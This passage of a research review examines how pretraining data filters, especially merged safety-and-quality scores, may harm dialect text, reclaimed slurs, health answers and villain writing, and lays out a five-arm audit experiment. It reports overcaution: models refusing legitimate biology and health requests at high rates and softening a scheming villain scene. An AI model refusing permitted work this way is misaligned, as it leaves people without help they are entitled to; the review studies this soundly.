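The closest follow-ups with larger models varied something other than the share of raw toxic text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text rated safe. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful pages that a language model had rewritten with warnings and context. This material was introduced at the beginning of training or after 20 or 60 per cent of it. Before any post-training, the safe-only model complied with harmful prompts most often. The earlier the rewritten material was introduced,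 the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text in the model's activations. Both results fit Li and colleagues' account, but the added text taught the models how to respond to harm as well as what it looks like.

Maini and colleagues partly separated these effects. Adding rewritten pages to their safe-only training text reduced compliance with harmful requests from 43.8 to 33.6 per cent, adding refusals reduced it to 25.1, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20.0. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the refusals and moral lessons, which explicitly teach the model how to behave. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI helped more than removing discussion of misbehaving AI.

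Larger models may not need extra toxic text to form a usable direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different points in its training. After 0.22 per cent of pretraining, they could already find a direction that makes the model behave like an "evil" character. This early direction still worked on the finished chat model, and a similar analysis of Apertus gave similar results. The direction formed even though Olmo 3's training text had been through a quality filter. But the team didn't vary the amount of toxic text, so more of it might still produce a cleaner direction.

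### Recognising hate and reclaimed slurs

Hate speech without slurs is harder to detect than open abuse, and a model's score depends heavily on how the auditor prompts it. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), standard prompting methods caught between 42 and 59 per cent of hateful posts. A system that drew on knowledge of the targeted communities caught 75 per cent and still passed about 97 per cent of harmless posts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which including the target of a post improved detection by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. A low score with one simple prompt therefore doesn't prove that a filter removed the necessary knowledge, so the auditor should try several prompts, including one with background on the targeted group.

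In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, each containing one of three reclaimed slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators labelled the posts containing the slur their own community had reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then used the posts to test four general models and four moderation systems. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority label (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the n-word, it was below zero for nearly every system. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

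Some models did better when told what reclaimed language is, and others did worse. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, adding a sentence that allowed reclaimed use raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts that a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are right. A system that called every post reclaimed would still score higher, at 0.74, because about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed. Chance and Chang attribute ShieldGemma's gain to a uniform drop in how likely it judged posts to break the rules. But the average drop was 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for attacks, so it may also have become slightly better at telling them apart.

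The labels are a weak standard because annotators agreed little with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The models also did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word, so some of the apparent disparity between communities may come from the labels. An auditor could use only posts on which nearly all annotators agree, and report how often one annotator matches the majority of the others.

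Chance and Chang can't say whether the failures come from training data, and they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) suggests that classifiers over-flag reclaimed language when most of their examples come from outside the group. A pretraining filter could cause the same imbalance by dropping friendly uses and leaving news reports of attacks. An auditor could test this by comparing models trained on C4 with and without its blocklist, since a word list can't distinguish the two uses.

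### Answering sensitive questions

An experiment with medical text provides the clearest evidence linking a pretraining filter to needless refusal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed whole documents for one model and only the medical tokens for others. They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained without the whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. When the researchers instead replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder, the model refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals.

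Both kinds of filtering also made health answers worse, though document filtering did less damage. The loss of knowledge persisted in larger models. At the largest size, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Larger filtered models got better at telling medical text from other text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model like this might learn to refuse every question about drugs while failing to distinguish a question about safe doses from one about poisoning. The researchers wanted the model to lose medical knowledge. A merged score that dropped sexual health pages could cause a similar loss by accident, though nobody ran the experiment with such a score.

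Current models rarely refuse ordinary health questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tests 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Several of the refused questions concerned psychiatric medication. *HealMed* (2026) covers medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu, and GPT-5.4 refused about two. These tests don't focus on sexual health, abuse or street drugs, so an auditor would need separate questions on those subjects.

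Biology produces many more refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a panel of models the same research prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.6 per cent for three models to 94.9 per cent for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the requests that the researchers wrote to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of legitimate requests but 51.9 per cent of borderline ones. Such large differences probably reflect the developers' safety policies more than their pretraining data. An auditor who found a high refusal rate could check whether the model answered the refused prompts accurately before post-training. If it did, a pretraining filter is an unlikely cause of the refusals.

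A single refusal rate is also too crude a measure for self-harm. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) separates refusing to help someone cause harm from refusing to engage with a person who is seeking help. A good answer to someone with suicidal thoughts might withhold information about methods but continue the conversation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found more empathy and apology in refusals about suicide and self-harm than in refusals about other subjects, but still recommends making them less judgemental. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of users and mental-health professionals, treats a refusal as part of a longer interaction, so auditors should also test the model's next few replies.

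Pretraining a model for safety doesn't have to make it refuse more often. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no clear increase in refusals from training on rewritten data. However, this result is about rewriting harmful text rather than deleting it.

### Cruel characters and contested views

Models are worse at playing villains than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to play 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally into four moral levels. Another model deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not malicious. In one scene between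 two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the manipulation with a shouting match.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the low villain scores, citing the Claude models' low rankings. But the two lowest scores belong to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they don't single out as strongly aligned. They also didn't compare any model before and after safety training, or with and without a pretraining filter. A filter could contribute by dropping crime novels and other dark fiction. The auditor can test this by having readers compare villains written by base models trained with and without the filter, before either model is trained to be helpful and polite.

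There is even less evidence on political views. Tilde, for instance, deleted Russian text on contested subjects without testing its model for political bias. To check whether filtering has made a model worse at representing political views, an auditor could ask it to argue each side of a dispute, mix its answers with statements by real supporters, and have other supporters pick out the statements that misrepresent their views. The auditor should include several positions within each side, because a model that describes a movement's leaders well could still misrepresent its ordinary members.

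### The case for leaving harmful text out

A model that has never seen some kinds of harmful text may be safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering can make it hard to restore knowledge about biological weapons. It proposes that filtering can remove precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests can emerge without any special facts. This would explain why filtering worked for weapons knowledge while Maini and colleagues' safe-only model became less safe. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two experiments also used different models, filters and tests.

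If this is right, a merged score could do its most lasting damage by removing factual text. A model trained without sexual health pages would lack the information in them, and removing insults wouldn't reliably make it polite.

Other experiments support reducing toxic text directly. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small share of unsafe examples to the training data of Llama-3.1-8B raised its rate of unsafe responses from 32.0 to 40.7 per cent on one test and from 62 to 86 per cent on another. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues rewrote hateful text and fine-tuned four models on the result. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42 to 18 per cent. But all of these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiments don't show what happens to a model that has never seen toxic text.

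*IF-GUIDE* (2025) is a better test of the opposing view because its method also works during pretraining. The method finds the tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence. At best, the resulting models were a tenth as toxic as untreated ones and a third as toxic as those treated with methods such as DPO. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, found that removing toxic sentences also reduced bias.

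A developer can try to teach a model to recognise harmful material later with labelled examples, but this doesn't always work. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) reports that training detectors on more data from a given community improved detection in one community but made little difference in another. Before relying on labelled examples, an auditor should plot accuracy against the number of examples for each kind of harm.

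### Evidence that would decide

For each behaviour, the deciding test compares models that differ only in the filter and go through the same post-training.

| Behaviour | Result that favours keeping some harmful text | Result that favours removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hate speech | The filtered model stays behind after both learn from the same labelled examples | The filtered model catches up |
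| Reclaimed slurs | Restoring posts by group members improves accuracy on posts with near-unanimous labels | Labelled examples alone give the same improvement |
| Sensitive questions | The filtered model makes more errors or refuses more harmless questions | Accuracy is equal, and the filtered model gives less dangerous advice |
| Political views | Supporters reject the filtered model's account of their views more often | Supporters accept both accounts equally often |
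| Cruel characters | The filtered base model already writes weaker villains | Villains get weaker only after safety training |
| Steering away from toxicity | At equal loss, the unfiltered model is less toxic after post-training | The filtered model is less toxic, or the two are equal |

The steering test should use the amount of toxic text that the developer's own filter removes, not 10 per cent. At small scale, it can be done with little compute. Li and colleagues trained each model in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so two runs with a filter and two without would take fewer than 800 GPU hours.

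## Showing whether merging caused the loss

A model may handle a dialect badly after strict filtering for any of three reasons. The model may have trained on too little text of any kind. The filter may have favoured other kinds of text, as almost any quality or safety score would. Or the developer may have lost useful documents by merging safety and quality into one score. To tell these causes apart, the auditor has to train several models on different selections from the same text.

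### The five-arm experiment

The auditor takes one pool of documents from the pipeline just before the developer applies the merged score. The auditor makes five training sets of equal size, called arms, from this pool and trains the same kind of model on the same number of tokens from each.

| Arm | How the auditor chooses the text |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Delete documents at random |
| Quality only | Keep the documents with the highest quality scores |
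| Safety only | Drop documents that fail the safety threshold, then delete more at random |
| Merged score | Apply the developer's own rule |
| Separate gates | Drop documents that fail the safety threshold, then keep the rest that score highest for quality |

The difference between the merged arm and random removal is the total loss from filtering with the merged score. Separate gates would cause some of that loss too, so the loss from merging is the difference between the merged arm and the gates arm. Comparing the quality-only and safety-only arms shows which judgement does more damage.

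If the merged score keeps 10 per cent of the pool's tokens, every other arm must keep 10 per cent too. The auditor should match the arms by token count rather than document count, because some quality classifiers favour long pages. An ordinary safety threshold removes only a small share of the text, and nobody uses one strict enough to remove 90 per cent, so the auditor must delete text at random from the safety-only arm to bring it down to 10 per cent.

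Many pairs of thresholds would give the gates arm a keep rate of 10 per cent, and an auditor could choose a pair that makes this arm look better than it should. For example, a loose safety threshold might let in more dialect text but also more abuse. The auditor should therefore set the safety threshold first, so that the gates arm contains no more harmful text than the merged arm, and then adjust the quality threshold until the two arms are the same size.

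The arms should also use the same underlying scores. Otherwise the gates arm might do better only because its classifier is better. *AQL-Lite* (2026), on Arabic language models, describes a suitable scorer, a single model that rates each document for quality and for six kinds of risk, such as hate and sexual content. The pipeline keeps a document if its quality is at least 0.7 and each risk is below its own limit. An auditor could build the gates arm from these seven scores and the merged arm from a weighted sum of them.

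This is harder when the merged score comes from a single prompt. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese web dataset whose rubric combines factual accuracy, reasoning, writing and harmful content in one rating. To build the gates arm, the auditor would have to split the rubric into two prompts and run both on the same models. Gan and colleagues tested their data by training four existing models further on its finance documents. All four improved on a finance benchmark, with Llama-3-8B rising from 13.9 to 29.5. That is good evidence that the documents are useful, but the models might have improved as much with documents chosen by separate scores, or with finance pages chosen at random.

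Ideally, no model should train on the same document twice. Training on 100 billion tokens at a keep rate of 10 per cent then requires a pool of a trillion tokens. With a pool that large, random removal does not make the model worse, because 100 billion tokens of training on the whole pool would also cover only a random tenth of it. If the pool is smaller, the auditor can train a sixth model on all of it for the same number of tokens. The difference between that model and the random-removal model is the effect of having less text.

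### Calculating the excess loss

Suppose an auditor runs the experiment and measures bits per byte (BPB) on unseen text in a dialect and in standard English. The figures in this table are invented.

| Arm | Dialect BPB | Standard English BPB | Excess dialect loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Quality only | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Safety only | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Separate gates | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
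| Merged score | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The *excess dialect loss* is the change in dialect BPB minus the change in standard English BPB, both measured from random removal:

excess loss = (*D*ₐ − *D*ᵣ) − (*S*ₐ − *S*ᵣ),

where *D* is BPB on the dialect, *S* is BPB on standard English, *a* is the arm and *r* is random removal. With the merged score, dialect BPB rises by 0.12 and standard English BPB falls by 0.02, so the excess loss is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

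The gates arm has an excess loss of 0.07, so filtering would have caused half of the total excess loss of 0.14 even with separate scores. Merging caused the other half. If dialect BPB in the gates arm had been 1.21 instead of 1.15, merging would have caused only 0.01 of the excess loss, and separating the scores would barely have helped dialect speakers.

The excess losses in the other two arms, quality only and safety only, add up to 0.08, about the same as for the gates. The merged score's excess loss is much larger, possibly because the score adds up two small penalties for dialect, like the weighted sum that dropped a harmless forum thread.

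An excess loss doesn't always mean that dialect speakers are worse off. If a filter lowered dialect BPB to 1.08 and standard English BPB to 0.90, the excess loss would be 0.03, even though the model would predict both varieties better than it does after random removal. The auditor should therefore report the change for each variety as well as the difference between them.

The same calculation works for other losses. The auditor can replace the dialect text with pages on a particular topic, or replace BPB with error rates on a task such as recognising hate speech.

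### What existing studies have tested

No published study seems to have directly compared models trained using merged scores with models trained using separate ones, but several have run other parts of the experiment.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* compares safety filtering with random removal. The researchers trained small models to fill in missing words in a corpus of about 100 million words that includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children. Classifiers labelled 3.39 per cent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of non-toxic sentences.

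Dropping the toxic sentences clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes, and slightly lowered its scores on tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. Dropping non-toxic sentences instead lowered those scores by about as much, but didn't reduce the preference for stereotypes as much. The loss of ability therefore seems to come from having less text, and most of the fall in stereotyping from removing toxic text. If only toxic sentences had been dropped, a reader might have concluded that the model needed them to learn grammar.

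A comparison like this is called a *size-matched control*. The same researchers used one when they added text. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped. This made the corpus 59 per cent larger and reduced the model's bias, but it also hurt performance. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences hurt performance as much but reduced bias only a little.

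The toxicity experiment has some weaknesses as a model for an audit. The researchers matched the number of sentences, but toxic sentences may be shorter or longer than others, so matching tokens would be safer. They repeated the gender-swapping experiment, but not the toxicity experiment, with four random seeds (the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its data). They also didn't test dialect.

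The amount of text a filter removes poorly predicts how much it harms the model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested models trained on the Pile with one source left out. Leaving out code and mathematics (19 per cent of the data) lowered question-answering scores by 0.1 per cent, while leaving out books (7 per cent) lowered them by 2.7 per cent. An auditor therefore can't replace the random-removal arm with a correction based on how much text the filter dropped.

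The effect of filtering also depends on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares a pool of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the full pool than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the full pool once they had trained for long enough. The full pool contained more unique text as well as more junk, so some of its advantage may come from quantity alone. Training on random subsets of the same size as the filtered versions would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of what the filter removed.

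Larger pools also need more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, the full pool overtook a filtered version after about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, three when it held 2 billion and ten when it held 10 billion. The paper estimates that for a web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, reaching that point would take about 2,000 times the computation it gives for the largest current models. So for most developers filtering will still improve average results, and the auditor's task is to find out who is worse off because of it.

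### Choosing the size of the models

Few auditors can afford to train five full-size models, so they need to know whether small ones would lead to the same conclusion. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 data recipes and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. When two recipes were compared using models with 150 million parameters, the one that did better also did better at 1 billion about 80 per cent of the time.

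That figure may be too optimistic for this experiment. Many of the pairs are very different datasets, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, while the merged and gates arms may share most of their documents. Differences between similar sets are smaller and easier to get wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the trends for different recipes often crossed as models grew, so the auditor should run at least two model sizes and check whether the cost of merging grows or shrinks.

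Using identical training settings for every arm can produce the wrong ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on either DCLM's data or a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM's data gave better results at one learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and worse results at a slightly higher one. The best learning rate depends on the data, and a developer would normally tune it for the final model.

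Wang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to train the small models at a thirtieth of the usual learning rate or less. Across 23 data recipes, the small models' ranking then correlated at more than 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. They ranked the recipes by how well the models predicted a general collection of text, so an auditor would need to check whether the method also works for dialect.

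Training five arms with three seeds each, at the *DataDecide* ratio of 100 training tokens per parameter, would take roughly 140 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for models with 150 million parameters and about 7,000 hours for models with a billion. These estimates assume the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

### Cheaper tests

Before training anything, the auditor can compare the documents in the merged and gates arms. If the two arms share 99 per cent of their tokens, merging is unlikely to have a large effect on the model. If they share 80 per cent, speakers of the dialect can read a sample of the documents that only the gates keep and another of those that only the merged score keeps. If the first sample contains much more of the dialect, merging is a plausible cause of the loss.

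The auditor can also remove one component of the score, rank the documents again, and keep the same number of tokens to see which documents enter and leave the selection. This is easy when the developer publishes the formula. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, scores each page from 0 to 132 based on seven ratings and lists their weights. Commercial bias counts for up to 24 points, so the auditor could subtract each page's points for it and rank the pages out of 108.

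The *RefinedGAW* score leaves out safety, but the same tool also rates content safety, so an auditor could add that rating to the sum. Any harmless pages that then fell out of the selection would show what merging does to this collection.

When a prompt produces the merged score, the auditor can delete the words about harm and score a sample again. For Ask-LLM, the shortened prompt would ask only whether a text is well formatted and contains usable knowledge. If the full prompt keeps 40 of 1,000 harmless dialect documents and the shortened one keeps 70 at the same overall keep rate, the words about harm caused the loss of 30 dialect documents. But removing a component doesn't give the same result as using separate gates. In the weighted-sum example, removing safety would put the harmless thread's score even further below the hateful essay's.

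To find out whether the dropped documents matter to a model, the auditor can start with a model trained on data filtered by the merged score and continue training two copies of it on the same number of tokens. One copy gets dialect documents that the merged score dropped but the gates would keep. The other gets text chosen at random from everything the merged score dropped. If dialect BPB falls much further in the first copy, the merged score discarded text that would have helped.

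The second copy is necessary because extra text of almost any kind can help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* shuffled the words within each of a set of web pages and added those pages to its pool. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the ordinary text plus twice as much scrambled text than with the ordinary text alone.

An auditor can also estimate the effect of quality filtering from existing models, as Veloso and colleagues did for queer slang with the *DataDecide* models. One group of recipes uses the same mix of web text with and without a quality filter that keeps the top 10 or 20 per cent. Measuring dialect BPB on those models would take no new training. The models can't show the effect of merging, because none of those filters has a version with separate gates.

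### Results that can mislead

Two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores for some recipes had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs of billion-parameter models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, changing only the random seed moved results by about twice the sampling error from the test questions, so an error bar based only on the number of questions would have been much too narrow.

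Suppose the gap between dialect and standard English BPB has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. With three runs per arm, the 95 per cent interval for the invented 0.07 increase in that gap from merging runs from about 0.02 to 0.12. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the interval would include zero, and the auditor couldn't claim that merging had any effect.

Results in the random-removal arm also depend on which documents happen to be selected. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that benchmark averages varied across random selections with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points, about as much as they varied across training seeds. The auditor should draw a new selection for each run of this arm.

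The choice of measure can reduce the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two data recipes would do better at a billion parameters. Predictions based on the 30-task average were right for 77.0 per cent of pairs when they used accuracy and similar scores, and for 83.7 per cent when they used BPB on the correct answers. Averaging the results from the last few saved copies of each model also helped in most cases, but it doesn't replace extra seeds, because all the copies come from the same run.

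Repeated documents can make a strict filter look worse or better than it is. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained models on 103 billion tokens and usually used each token at most twice. It had too little Arabic for this, so it repeated the data ten times when the filter kept 10 per cent and five times when it kept 20 per cent. Comparing those two Arabic models therefore tests repetition as well as the filter. Equal keep rates prevent this in the five-arm experiment, unless one arm repeats its highest-scoring documents.

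Standard benchmarks may show no loss. The ten that Magnusson and colleagues used are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, written in standard English. In the invented example, the merged score improves BPB on standard English, so it might get the best results on all ten benchmarks while making the model much worse at the dialect. Each arm needs tests in the language or on the subject that the filter dropped.

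Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If merging had no effect and an auditor tested 20 unrelated dialects and topics at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. The auditor should name two or three groups in advance, preferably those with the lowest keep-rate ratios, and use new seeds to confirm any unexpected loss in other groups.

Post-training can hide a gap that pretraining caused, so the auditor should test all five models before post-training, give them all the same post-training, and test them again. If the gap disappears, users may never notice the effect of merging, or the model may only have learned to do well on that kind of test. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* cites earlier research in which corrections made after training hid bias from simple tests without fully removing it.

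Extra training doesn't always close a gap either. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the researchers pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them all on the same task data. The models still scored an average of 0.4 points lower for each year between their pretraining data and the test data.

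## Separating the scores or repairing a merged one

A team can use the five-arm experiment to choose a remedy. If the model trained with separate gates handles a dialect clearly better than the one trained with the merged score, the team should separate the two judgements. If both models handle it equally badly, separation would achieve little, and the team has to change a threshold, narrow what the safety filter targets, keep the harmful text in another form, or filter less.

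### Rating quality and safety apart

The most detailed tool for this is *propella-1*, a family of three open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model labels documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value, reasoning, commercial bias, safety and the presence of personal information. A developer can then set a separate condition for each property and see which one a document failed. The team labeled a sample of Nemotron-CC, which its developers had already sorted into quality tiers, and found thin content and heavy marketing even in the "high" tier.

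Some entries still merge judgements that a developer might want to keep apart. Safety, for example, has a single five-level scale. The middle level covers pornography, graphic violence and graphic medical descriptions, so a developer who drops that level to remove pornography also loses some medical text, unless the filtering rule exempts pages that another entry marks as medical. The next level groups hate speech with self-harm and dangerous instructions.

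The writing quality entry could penalize dialect. The top grade requires "error-free grammar" and the second requires correct grammar, while the third, "adequate", allows some errors and lists casual blogs and user reviews as examples. If the model counts dialect grammar as an error, a filter with the second grade as its minimum would drop most dialect text, but lowering the minimum to the third might keep it. None of the 18 entries records dialect, so the team would have to test this with its own labelled documents.

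The evidence for the tool is still limited. Its developers compared its ratings of 3,000 documents with Gemini 3 Pro's rather than with people's, and the largest model scored 0.78 out of 1 for agreement. They haven't yet trained a language model on text selected this way. At the speed they measured, the tool would also need about 67,000 GPU hours to rate the English documents that Godey and colleagues scored in about 2,800. The team has released ratings for three billion documents, but the English web pages among them all come from Nemotron-CC's high-quality tier, so the ratings can't be used to study what a quality filter dropped.

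Rating quality and safety separately helps only if the ratings stay separate until the team decides which text to keep. A team that added safety to a composite score like Poolside's would again have a single score covering both.

The Arabic pipeline in *AQL-Lite* keeps its quality score and six risk scores separate. The limit is 0.5 for five of the risks and 0.4 for the sixth, "harm", which the scorer recognises least well (its F1 is 0.86 for harm and between 0.94 and 0.98 for the others). A stricter limit for an unreliable category catches more harmful text but also drops more harmless text. The pipeline saves every document's scores and the reason for any rejection, so an auditor could count the documents that failed only the limit on harm and have people read a sample.

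The same pipeline shows why gates can't restore text that earlier steps removed. Before scoring, it drops any document that contains a word from a list of "high-risk/low-signal" terms, which again merges safety and quality in a single blocklist. It then drops everything a classifier labels as dialect, reducing the collection from 325 to 275 billion tokens. The developers did this because they wanted a model for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and they warn against assuming it handles dialects well. Training on their cleaned text instead of raw web text raised average scores on four Arabic tests by 3.5 points. But the cleaning combined scoring with dialect removal, deduplication, and other steps, so the result is weak evidence of the gates' effect.

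*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* describes a simpler version for the Hindi model LilMoo, with one prompt for educational value and another for toxicity. The team put documents with a toxicity rating of 4 or 5 in a separate file and released it, instead of deleting them. The file holds 0.6 per cent of the documents and 1.7 per cent of the tokens. Anyone can check which dialects or topics it contains, and the team can restore documents if the classifier was wrong.

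Even here, the separation is incomplete, because the prompt for educational value gives the lowest rating to any text with "NSFW content". The second version of LilMoo used only Hindi text with an educational rating of 3 or more, so a page on sexual health could have an acceptable toxicity rating and still be excluded for its educational rating. Deleting the NSFW phrase from the prompt and rating a sample again would show how many pages it affects.

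The toxicity classifier needs checking too. It correctly labelled 89.6 per cent of its test documents as toxic or acceptable, with an F1 of 0.74 averaged over the two labels. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 6 per cent of the test documents as toxic, ten times the share that the team set aside from the full collection. The test documents were therefore probably more toxic than the collection, so the classifier's error rate on the collection may differ. A team that adopts separate scores should measure each one's errors on a random sample of its own data.

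### Setting thresholds within groups

A team can also keep its scores and change how it applies them. *Apertus* describes removing the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The developers trained a separate classifier for each language, so a score of 0.6 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.6 in Dutch. Ranking documents only against others in the same language avoids that comparison. Removing the same share from each language also means that every language keeps 95 per cent of its documents at this step, so the keep-rate ratio between any two of them is 1.

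Removing the same share of documents from each language does not equalise the errors. Suppose that 1 per cent of documents in language A and 10 per cent in language B are toxic, that both classifiers rank documents perfectly, and that the filter removes 5 per cent of each language. In A, it removes all the toxic documents and about 4 per cent of the harmless ones. In B, it removes no harmless documents but leaves half the toxic ones, which make up 5.3 per cent of the remaining documents.

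The team could instead choose each threshold so that the filter drops the same share of harmless documents, say 1 per cent, in every language. This is fairer to people who write harmless text, but it requires people to label harmless documents in each language, and more toxic text may still remain in one language than in another. Usually no set of thresholds can equalise the text removed, the harmless text lost and the toxic text left across languages, so the team has to decide which matters most and report that choice.

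Setting a threshold for each language doesn't protect the dialects within that language. If African American Language (AAL) makes up 0.1 per cent of the English documents, a filter could drop half of the AAL documents while still keeping 95 per cent of English documents overall. Setting a separate threshold for each dialect would depend on dialect labels, which are often wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 documents as dialect, but only 400 of them are. The filter drops the 50 with the highest toxicity scores, and 40 of those are real dialect. The team would report a keep rate of 95 per cent for the dialect when the true figure is 90 per cent. Any dialect documents that the classifier missed would also face the ordinary English threshold. Until speakers of the dialect have confirmed that most of the labels are right, it is safer to set thresholds by source or register, because a program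 can identify a forum more reliably than a dialect.

The Apertus team also filtered for quality within languages. For 20 large languages, they used data filtered to the top third of documents by quality. For smaller languages, they took a random third without filtering for quality, so that each language kept roughly its natural share. A team could do the same for a dialect by taking a random sample of the documents that pass the safety gate. The sample would contain more junk than a selection by score, but it wouldn't favour the dialect documents that look most like standard English.

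### Removing one named hazard

A team worried mainly about a particular danger can filter for that and leave other text alone. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise such documents, ran it over the pretraining data and trained new models on what was left. They started from a larger pool to keep the number of documents equal in the filtered and unfiltered training sets, so a shortage of text can't explain the results.

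Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The filtered model was not significantly worse than the unfiltered one at general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. The experiment didn't test dialect or informal writing, although a filter for weapons knowledge should rarely affect everyday conversation.

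A large model given a written list of prohibited content did best on made-up test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 against the small model's 0.94. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after the small model, training on the filtered data no longer reduced hazardous knowledge and even raised it slightly. They suspect that the made-up documents didn't resemble real training text. A team should test any new safety classifier on real pages, preferably by training a model on the filtered data.

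A weapons filter does nothing about insults, pornography or bank statements. A team worried about all of them would need several narrow filters, and the filters' mistakes would add up. Still, each filter targets a specific category, so readers can judge whether a dropped document belonged to it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters even more narrowly, targeting individual words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them. With placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was a thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage than document removal to the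 model's ability to predict biology text, which they wanted to preserve.

Token filtering could remove a quoted obscenity from a court report and keep the rest, and it could keep a friendly thread despite one crude joke. A model that read slurs without learning to predict them might learn to recognise them in context without learning to write them. Neither idea has been tested, because the experiments covered only medicine. Toxicity may be harder to locate, since hate speech can consist entirely of ordinary words. A biased token classifier would also do damage. If it flagged reclaimed slurs, the placeholder method would remove those words from the friendly conversations the model reads.

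### Rewriting or labelling harmful text

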